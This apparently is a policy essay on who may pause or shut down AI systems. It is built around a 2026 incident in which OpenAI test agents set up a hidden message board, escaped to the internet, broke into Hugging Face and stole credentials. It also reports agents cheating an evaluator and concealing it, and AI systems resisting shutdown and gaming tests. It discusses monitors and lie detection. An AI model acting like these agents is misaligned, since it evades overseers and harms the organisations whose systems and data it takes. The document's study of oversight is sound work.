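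Agents were leaving notes for one another by 12 May. Around 26 May an internal team saw some of this activity, along with internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June a security alert led responders to a test in which agents were using a shared software store as a message board and a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

Agents used the store so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Responders took it offline the next day after discovering that agents had gained administrator rights over it. The responders reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July and restarted the security tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents were on the internet again. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

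The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach, a blogger who went through the company's timeline. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

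A new alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as login keys, and took control of an underlying machine. On 20 July the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. It reported that the related models had been shut down by 23 July, but six days later it found another version and stopped that too.

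Both sides of the shutdown debate can cite this record. On 19 July the agents did serious damage in an afternoon, so a rule that made responders wait for 193 governments would have been absurd. But the power to shut a system down gives little protection if whoever holds it misjudges the danger. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI had a genuine warning and full power to stop the test. It decided to carry on, and nobody outside the company knew enough to object.

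OpenAI has since reversed its default. Its monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. After the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule the responders would probably have paused the June test, because they had already traced the alert to real activity. OpenAI also judges, in hindsight, that its new monitoring would have called in the security team more than a day before the break-in.

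### How long outsiders waited

Hugging Face learned who had attacked it nine days after the break-in began. Other victims waited longer. The Australian government learned only on 10 September that in June AI agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. For at least ten weeks, the government could not have taken part in any decision about the agents.

By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. So it took months just to identify the interested parties. A shutdown rule that gives everyone affected a say would have to work before anyone knows who they are.

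An independent account of the July attack took about four weeks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

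The speed limited the investigation. The investigators did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went or how well the company had responded. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where it states otherwise in the report. Most of the agents' records were extremely long, so the investigators relied heavily on one of OpenAI's own models to read them, and they found that it made mistakes. They had planned to stay two days, but they did not receive records covering the vast majority of the agents involved until their third visit.

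### Pauses that companies chose

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after finding signs that its Claude models might have reached the internet during tests. Anthropic dates the earliest of these incidents to April, so at least twelve weeks passed before the company noticed. It told the public on 30 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company also paused some training. Its own tests soon resumed, but external testing of unreleased models stayed paused for "several weeks" before restarting by 31 August, Reuters reported.

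After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models, including its next model, Astra, for two weeks. It disclosed the pause on 18 August, when its largest planned runs were still on hold, according to Fortune (2026). On 7 August it had also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

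In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which would mean the company waited more than two weeks to act. A September report from Press Trust of India gives 20 September, which fits an 11-day pause much better.

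During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws before restarting, but did not announce the restart until about three weeks later. In the same week, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

These pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes stop their own work, but weaker evidence that they will switch off a popular product, since most of the paused work was training and testing that customers never saw. The Claude models that the American government forced offline in June were already on the market. Anthropic had opened one of them, Mythos, to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.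 Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that dozens of prominent security leaders warned the action could weaken American defences against hackers.

The companies also decided alone when to restart, and those decisions were much less urgent. If reviewers had kept OpenAI's large training run off for another month, the company would have lost time and money, but no agent in that run could have attacked anyone. A restart, like a launch, resembles a reply to an alien signal, so the astronomers' rule makes more sense for restarts than for shutdowns.

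### Diplomatic time

The main United Nations forum on AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met in Geneva in July 2026, the month of the break-in, and will next meet in May 2027. The Hugging Face affair lasted seven weeks, from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July to METR's report, so six affairs of that length could take place one after another between the two meetings. Governments and others discuss AI at the Dialogue, but it cannot order a shutdown, and the UN's scientific panel on AI only advises. The Security Council can meet within hours, but any of its five permanent members can veto an order.

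Two governments can move faster. On 25 September the United States and China announced a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, and regular talks that would continue in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from both, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither statement defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

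The channel was still a plan eight weeks later. Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed setting it up among the aims of the talks, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports. This is not unusually slow, since Washington and Moscow took ten weeks to open their hotline after signing the agreement in 1963, even though they already agreed on what a nuclear emergency was.

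At the meeting, Xi Jinping called for closer coordination on AI risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, the United States had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

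| What people had to do | How long it took |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: rule out a false alarm or pause (new rule) | 30 minutes |
| OpenAI: begin stopping the tests after the 19 July alert | 5.5 hours |
| Hugging Face: cut off the agents once they were in its systems | 2 days |
| Hugging Face: learn whose agents they were | 9 days |
| OpenAI: begin stopping the tests after the 27 June alert | 22 days |
| METR: publish a review after agreeing its terms | 28 days |
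| United States and China: open the channel after announcing it | more than 7 weeks |
| Australia: learn of the access to the Medicare portal | at least 10 weeks |
| UN Global Dialogue: meet again | 10 months |

Even a working US–China channel would only carry warnings, and it would leave out the other 191 members of the United Nations, including Australia, whose portal the agents had accessed. But a warning within a day would be a large improvement on ten weeks, and governments could receive one without first agreeing on how to respond.

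### How health emergencies work

The World Health Organization (WHO) already runs an emergency procedure that covers almost every country, under the International Health Regulations of 2005. A government should assess an urgent outbreak within 48 hours of hearing about it and, if it could be an international emergency, notify the WHO within another 24 hours. The WHO's director-general then consults a committee of experts and decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern. The declaration comes with recommendations, which lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them.

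The director-general can declare an emergency without a vote by states and against the advice of the expert committee. In July 2022 Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one over mpox, although nine committee members opposed it and six supported it. The director-general must consult the country where the outbreak began, but that country cannot veto the declaration.

The procedure can still be slow. The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Its committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, 30 days after learning of the cluster. In 2014, it declared an emergency over Ebola more than four months after Guinea reported an outbreak. If doctors had needed a declaration before they could isolate a patient, many more people would have caught these diseases.

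They do not need one, and neither does a government that wants to close a border. Under Article 43 of the regulations, a country may take stricter measures than the WHO recommends, within limits. If the measures seriously disrupt travel or trade, the country must inform the WHO within 48 hours of taking them, give its scientific reasons, and review them within three months.

Compliance is the weak point. Many governments restricted travel in early 2020 without reporting it as Article 43 requires, and the WHO had no way to punish them. Countries also hesitate to report outbreaks because others may respond by cutting off their trade. The United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, left the WHO in January 2026. A similar system for AI would probably have the same problems, and it would also depend on companies, which don't sign treaties and have secrets to protect.

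### Stop first, review later

The same order of events would suit AI. A compromise between the off switch and worldwide consultation could have four rules:

1. The operator, or the government of a country where a system runs, may pause it there without asking anyone.
2. Whoever orders the pause tells the other countries where the system runs, and any known victims, within 24 hours.
3. Independent reviewers from more than one country report within 30 days. The system stays off until then unless they release it sooner, except for services that people cannot safely do without. After 30 days the operator may restart it, unless a government with authority over it extends the pause and publishes its reasons.
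4. Nobody deletes the weights, stored memories or records before the review ends.

This combination is original to this reference, and its time limits are only illustrative, but its parts have precedents. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the United States also combines an immediate stop with preserved weights and a later appeal, but it would give other countries no role. The prompt notice and the duty to review come from the health regulations.

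If OpenAI had followed these rules and its new 30-minute standard on 27 June, the July test would have been off when the break-in began two weeks later. Permission to stop would not have been enough by itself, because OpenAI already had it and did not use it. The third rule would have mattered more, because the company took the compromised store offline on 5 July but restarted testing two days later without understanding what the agents had been doing. Outside reviewers might have missed the danger too, but they would have had a reason to ask about the message board.

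METR's review shows that outsiders can produce a useful first account in about 30 days. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including how training led to the behaviour, could take weeks or months. The first report should address only what happened and whether it is safe to restart. The 30-day limit should start when the reviewers receive the records they need, because a company could otherwise use up the time by handing them over slowly. This also gives the company a reason to hurry.

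OpenAI preserved the main model behind the attack but says it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" it (OpenAI, 2026). METR's team could read what the model had written during the attack but could not question it or rerun the test. A review can benefit fully from a preserved model only if someone can run it under strict isolation. Running it creates some danger, so reviewers should do so only when the records are not enough to answer the question.

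**Honest reporting.** A company that faces 30 days offline after every serious alert may be tempted to classify fewer alerts as serious. METR's investigators felt a similar pressure. They write that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their wording. The temptation would be weaker if reviewers could bring a system back online within a day or two after a false alarm, or if the law punished concealment much more heavily than the incident itself.

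If the reviewers think a system is unsafe but its operator and the host government both want it running again, it restarts after 30 days under the third rule. Giving the reviewers a veto would prevent this, but few powerful states would accept one over their own companies. Other countries could still cut the system's connections within their own borders, and they would have an independent report to justify it.

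In the invented Canadian case, Canada could have the copies on its own soil paused within hours and would tell Ireland and Singapore within a day. Irish hospitals could keep using the scheduling program, cut off from everything else. Canada could not force Singapore to stop its copies, but Singapore's government would know about the stolen passwords and could order a pause itself. If it refused, those copies would keep running. A treaty could require each country to honour another's emergency request for 30 days. To guard against false accusations, the request would have to come with evidence.

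### Who could accept it

People who want an immediate off switch would lose very little, because nobody would need permission to stop a system. They might object to the rule against deletion if they feared someone could steal a dangerous model. A narrow exception could allow the deletion of a system that its keepers could no longer store safely.

The rules would satisfy much of the moral case for protecting AI, since that case is strongest against deletion, which the rules forbid during the review. People who think that moral status belongs to the running process, or that the right against "unwarranted deactivation" covers pauses, would still object. Supporters of the strict consensus-to-stop rule would have to reject the compromise. Those who only want to ban irreversible decisions by one party could accept it, then ask for worldwide agreement before any deletion after the review.

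Companies might accept a pause with a time limit and published reasons more readily than an open-ended order. Anthropic objected to the evidence and procedure behind the June directive, not to the power itself, and that suspension lasted 19 days, which would have fallen within the 30-day limit. Companies would find foreign reviewers harder to accept. OpenAI limited what METR could examine and publish even after inviting the team in, and it would presumably show less to a panel that included Chinese officials.

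People who want to halt the development of superintelligence think the compromise acts too late, because it applies only after a system has misbehaved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require approval before a large training run starts. The treaty's supporters could still accept the compromise in the meantime, since governments need practice notifying and inspecting one another before they can enforce anything stricter.

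Strategists who expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects would doubt that a government would report an incident that revealed how advanced its AI was. Their doubt is reasonable, and the first reports between Washington and Beijing will probably concern accidents that are already public or that threaten both countries. Even these reports would help a government tell an accident from an attack.

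The largest obstacle at present is political. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, and his administration would probably see a compulsory international review as that kind of regulation. But companies could adopt most of the rules without a treaty. OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused their own work, disclosed incidents and told many of the victims, and OpenAI has let outsiders investigate one incident. Neither company has promised to keep a system off until reviewers from several countries have reported.

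## Who should sit on the panel, and what power it should have

Anyone who wants a panel of outsiders to review an AI shutdown, or to advise on a reply to aliens, has to decide who should sit on it and what power it should have. The engineers who understand an AI system best usually work for the company that built it. The people whom a bad decision would hurt may live in countries with no AI industry. A government might welcome a report from a group of foreign scientists but refuse to let them shut an AI system down.

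### Whom the public would trust

In September 2019 the polling firm Survation asked 2,017 adults in the UK how humanity should decide on its response if scientists received an unambiguous message from aliens on a distant planet. Peter Hatfield, an astrophysicist, and Leah Trueblood, a legal scholar, commissioned the survey for *SETI and Democracy*.

| Who should determine the response | Share |
|---|---|
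| A team of scientists | 39% |
| Elected representatives | 15% |
| A planet-wide referendum | 11% |
| A citizens' assembly of randomly selected adults | 11% |
| Don't know | 23% |

Scientists were the most popular choice by a wide margin, but 37% of people chose one of the other three options, which all give the decision to the public or its representatives. The question also allowed only one answer. When Hatfield and Trueblood asked it in person, most people tried to suggest a mixture.

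In answer to a second question, 56% said they would vote to make contact in a worldwide referendum on whether to reply, and 13% said they would vote against. The rest would not vote or did not know. Support for contact was higher among men (65%) than women (47%). A referendum would therefore probably favour replying, at least in Britain, though a 2015 YouGov poll found a narrower margin of 46% to 33% for communicating with aliens.

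Survation recruited respondents through an online panel and weighted them by age, sex, region, income, education and past votes. Hatfield and Trueblood stress that the survey covered only one country, at an exceptional time for its democracy. Britain was then disputing its departure from the European Union, which may have put people off both politicians and referendums.

The result is a poor guide to AI because many leading AI scientists work for the companies whose systems a panel would judge, while an astronomer who detects a signal has no comparable conflict of interest. In the poll published with the Pro-Human AI Declaration, American voters said how much control humans should keep over AI, but they weren't asked which humans should have it, so neither survey shows whom people would trust to shut an AI system down.

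### Questions of fact and questions of value

Hatfield and Trueblood think experts should settle questions that have clear answers and political representatives should settle trade-offs. They endorse the view, which they attribute to Churchill, that scientists should be "on tap, but not on top". But their own plan gives scientists more power than that view suggests. Scientists nominated by broad groupings such as the global north and south would drive the process, consulting the public through polls and citizens' assemblies. Ideally, legislators who specialise in science would also take part.

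Hatfield and Trueblood also doubt that a careful balance would survive a real emergency. Politicians led the early response to the COVID-19 pandemic, and the two knew of no country that had handed lockdown decisions to an independent body. The public quickly learned that scientists disagreed. Hatfield and Trueblood expect politicians and scientists to dominate a first contact just as easily.

The distinction between fact and value is still useful in the invented Canadian case. Security engineers should answer whether the copies took passwords and whether they can still reach other computers. But engineers have no special expertise in how long Irish patients should wait for operations to keep strangers' bank accounts safe. Whether the system can feel anything is partly a scientific question, but how much risk people should accept for its sake is a value judgment.

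Even on a factual question, a large group of amateurs can sometimes match a few experts. If 85 citizens were each right 60% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 97% of the time, as would a majority of five judges who were each right 84% of the time. But members of a real assembly hear the same witnesses, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The better reason to include citizens is that they can speak for the people who bear the burdens.

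### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026), the panel aims to do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. The panel's *FAQ* reports that more than 2,600 people applied. The secretary-general chose 40 of them, with no more than two of any nationality, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

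The members come from 37 countries, and eight of them are from Africa. The United States, China and Germany have two members each. They all serve as individuals and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could bias them. Disclosure alone would not stop a member with ties to an AI company from helping to judge that company.

The panel studies only non-military uses of AI and cannot set or enforce rules, but its findings need no approval from the UN. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. The AI panel can therefore publish unwelcome findings more easily, though governments can also more easily ignore them because they never agreed to the text.

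The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report on 1 July 2026, ten days before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The panel warned that people lacked reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It also noted that there were no scientific guarantees that agents would follow instructions, and that some had already disobeyed them.

The panel's second publication, a brief titled *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, dealt with the break-in itself. It came out on 21 September, 62 days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It argues that stopping the agents this time does not guarantee that people will be able to stop more capable ones, but it does not estimate how likely or how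 near a severe loss of control might be.

In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel accepts that neglect of basic cybersecurity is the obvious explanation for the incident. It worries more that the way companies now train agents can give them aims nobody intended, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide what they do. Neither company had reason to volunteer such a strong conclusion. However, the panel published it in an unedited version and relied on the companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research rather than its own inspection.

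The brief also reviews safeguards from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up* describes several of them, including kill switches, as measures the panel wants, but the panel presents them as options for governments and makes no recommendations.

Maria Ressa, the journalist who chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio, said it includes a finding only if there is broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Members need not endorse every point, so a single sceptic cannot block the report. But the panel warns that governments may not have good evidence until it is too late to act on it, and requiring broad consensus makes that problem worse.

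Politics has already weakened the panel's standing. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the Assembly created the panel by consensus but approved its members six months later by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China and Russia voted in favour. The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, opposed the appointments even though the panel can only write reports.

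### The former presidents' panel

The Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly, an association of former Assembly presidents, convened a smaller group of experts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), whose advice went further. *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) urged the Assembly to hold a special session on AGI. It also proposed a global observatory to give early warnings, an international system for certifying safe AGI, a framework convention, and a study of whether to create a UN agency.

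The group had less standing than the UN's scientific panel, because former presidents hold no office and states had not asked for the report. Its freedom to make recommendations is an advantage, but governments can easily ignore advice from people they did not appoint.

Bengio served on this panel, co-chaired the UN's, and signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. He is one of the most respected researchers in the field, so the invitations are understandable. But if the same few experts advise every body, agreement among those bodies is weaker evidence than it appears.

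### People inside the companies

Unlike both UN groups, a company's board can order managers to switch a system off the same day. OpenAI announced in 2024 that a committee of its directors could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

OpenAI's board also shows how such power can fail. In November 2023 the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. A board that overrules a popular chief executive needs support from staff and investors, who usually benefit financially when the company grows. The board also depends on what managers tell it. Before the Hugging Face attack, even the OpenAI leaders responsible for incidents did not know that agents were using a message board.

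Outsiders who work inside the company could reduce that dependence. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting independent evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

How much these evaluators can find will depend on their access. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send a system questions and read its answers miss problems they could find by examining its internal workings and training records. METR's visit to OpenAI in the summer was an early trial of the idea, and the company limited what the visitors could examine and publish.

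Evaluators would be more independent if a company had to give a regulator its reasons for ending the arrangement. It would also help to pay them from a common fund to which all large developers contributed. Most important, evaluators should be free to tell a government about an urgent danger without first asking the company. These changes would not let evaluators stop a system, but a warning like the one OpenAI's staff dismissed on 27 June would have reached somebody with no reason to keep the test running.

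The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, also combines internal and external scrutiny. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but no court can enforce it. The US was the only government to sign, so people elsewhere who depend on these systems gain no commitments they can insist on.

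The next table compares these bodies with the SETI advisory group and the European Commission.

| Body | Who chooses its members | Can it look inside a company? | Can it stop a system or a reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | The secretary-general proposes, the General Assembly appoints | Only if invited | No |
| Former presidents' panel | Former presidents of the Assembly | Only if invited | No |
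| SETI advisory group | The International Academy of Astronautics | Not relevant | No |
| Company board | Usually shareholders or existing directors | Yes, through managers | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the agreement with the company | As far as the company allows | Only if the company agrees |
| European Commission | European governments and parliament | Yes, by law | Yes, in the EU market |

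### What experts think would work

A survey of experts gives some idea of how these arrangements compare with more ambitious ones. In late 2023, 338 people from 65 countries signed in to a study on governing AGI, and 229 of them answered at least one question. They could read one another's comments and revise their answers until the deadline. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports how many rated each of five models of global governance as highly or very highly effective:

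- 51% for a body of governments, companies, academics and civil society groups, assisted by specialised AI systems that check compliance;
- 47% for a UN agency for AGI that shares some work with existing agencies;
- 45% for AGI that nobody owns, emerging from many developers as the internet did;
- 42% for putting the most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres, with equal access for every country in the treaty;
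- 41% for a UN agency with separate divisions for AGI and for more specialised AI.

These differences are too small to show which model had the most support. The participants were not a random sample, and 76% of those who gave their sex were men. They could also approve of several models at once. Almost the same share thought a UN agency would work as thought a system with no owner would, though the two models are nearly opposites. Jerome Glenn, who chaired the former presidents' panel, also heads The Millennium Project, so the panel and the project cannot count as independent support for a UN agency.

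Participants agreed more about the off switch. When they rated design features for a UN agency, 70% gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to the ability of both people and automatic systems to turn off an AGI that violates its operating rules. Only 38% rated an independent monitoring system modelled on the IPCC that highly. Participants seem more certain that someone should be able to turn an AGI off than about who that should be, though the governance models were rated on a different scale, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

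One participant warned that turning off an AGI could be destructive, and that human error or an attacker might trigger the switch. They suggested switching off individual modules instead. Another asked who would regulate the regulators. The study took place more than two years before the incidents of 2026, which might have changed some answers.

### Advice or binding power

UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded to the panel's September brief by calling for a new international body to set standards for AI, according to Digital Trends. Binding power would prevent companies and governments from ignoring a warning, but it would also make seats on the panel more contested. The United States voted against the current panel's members even though that panel has no binding power, so it would presumably resist one that could shut down an American company's system.

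A large international panel would also be too slow to order emergency stops. It would be better suited to deciding what happens after a pause, such as whether a system is safe to restart or whether anyone may delete it.

A useful middle course between advice and a veto is "comply or explain", a term from British company law. The government would have to follow the panel's recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing within, say, 14 days. The government would keep the final decision, but voters, courts and other countries could judge its reasons. The panel would also need a legal right to see the relevant records, because a government could easily dismiss a recommendation based only on what the company had chosen to disclose.

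Under a different proposal, an expert panel would declare when an intelligence explosion had begun, meaning a period in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that progress far outpaces human control. Governments would agree beforehand, while they could deliberate calmly, on how to respond. The panel would decide only a question of fact, leaving the political choices to governments.

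The voting rule would be important. Suppose an explosion has begun and each of 40 members has a 70% chance of recognising it, independently of the others. A panel that needs 32 votes to declare an explosion would succeed only 11% of the time, while one that needs 21 would succeed more than 99% of the time. If there is no explosion but each member has a 30% chance of wrongly seeing one, the panel that needs 21 votes would raise a false alarm only 0.2% of the time. Members who read the same evidence would share some of their mistakes, so the real figures would be less reassuring, but requiring broad consensus would still make a late declaration much more likely.

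A panel would also have to resist pressure. If its declaration could halt the world's most valuable companies, members might delay it to wait for another month of data, and governments might pressure members they know. Most of the evidence would be inside the companies, so a panel without its own access would depend on developers to report that their own work had become dangerous enough to stop.

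### Whether a few countries would decide for everyone

Africa has twice as many members on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as the United States and China together. Critics' frequent complaint that expert panels speak for a handful of rich countries therefore does not fit this panel's membership, though it fits the AI industry much better. The panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Institutions in the two countries produced 94 of 2025's 107 notable models, according to figures from the panel's report cited in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

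Most other countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models, so a panel chosen for technical skill and access would consist largely of people from two countries, many with ties to the companies. If members were instead chosen to represent the world, they would have to rely on what those people told them. The UN panel was international, but the account it used of the Hugging Face attack came mostly from American companies and investigators.

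Training and access might solve this, but more seats would not. If governments paid for engineers from many countries to work alongside the embedded evaluators, more people could check the first account at the next review. OpenAI and Anthropic might object that each additional visitor could leak trade secrets. That is a fair concern and a reason to limit the number of visitors, but not their nationalities.

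The members could also vary with the case. The UN panel has nationals of Canada and Singapore but none of Ireland, where patients depend on the password-collecting system. A review of that system should include someone chosen by the Irish, whether or not Ireland builds advanced AI. When an incident affects a hundred organisations, as the 2026 attacks did, not all of them can have a seat. The organisers could draw citizens by lot from the affected countries to advise on the trade-offs, while the technical reviewers work out what happened.

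### Whether to hear the AI system

A panel deciding whether to delete a system could also question the system. In the Canadian case, the system might be able to explain why the copies collected passwords and whether any are still running elsewhere. If the system may have moral status, the panel also has a moral reason to hear it before making an irreversible decision, since a hearing is a small burden compared with the harm of a wrongful deletion.

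The obvious problem is that the system may have a stake in the outcome. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. According to the panel's brief, OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator in the 2026 incident and tried to hide it.

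Investigators could begin with questions whose answers they already know from the system's logs. If the system lies about those, they have little reason to believe its other answers. They could also question several copies separately, since a contradiction would show that at least one account was wrong. Agreement would prove little, because the copies share the same training and may give the same false answer.

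They could also reduce the system's reason to lie. A system that expects to be deleted if it admits taking the passwords has more to gain from denying it than one whose weights the panel has promised to preserve whatever it says. The panel would have to keep that promise, because deceiving the system to get a confession would teach later models, whose training data may include the case, not to trust such offers.

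Researchers can also examine a system's internal activity, not just its answers. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones by the activity inside a language model. It was right 71% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, which is better than guessing but too weak to settle a case. If 10 of a system's 100 statements were false and the classifier was right 80% of the time about both kinds, it would flag 8 false statements and 18 true ones, so most of the flagged statements would be true. Investigators could use it to decide which statements to examine further.

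Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and investigators can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) describes reading it as a promising but fragile way to spot bad intentions, because changes in how companies train models could make the written reasoning less revealing.

Until these methods improve, a panel should give more weight to statements that damage the system's own case. If the system reveals a hidden copy, engineers can confirm the admission by finding the copy, but they can't check a statement that it is sorry and would like to keep running. Even a damaging admission deserves some caution, because a capable system might confess to a small fault to distract from a larger one.

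A human advocate would be a more practical way for an AI system to be heard than a vote. If each running copy had a vote, a system could win any decision by copying itself, and if all copies shared one, somebody would have to decide which copy cast it. New Zealand's Whanganui River has two guardians who speak for it, one chosen by the Crown and one by the Māori tribes with interests in the river. An advocate for an AI system could likewise argue for preserving it and challenge weak evidence against it, but would have no power to delay a pause.

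The hearing should take place after the pause, with the system running on isolated computers. If it argued its case while still connected to the hospitals and the port, it could act on its guess about how the panel would decide.
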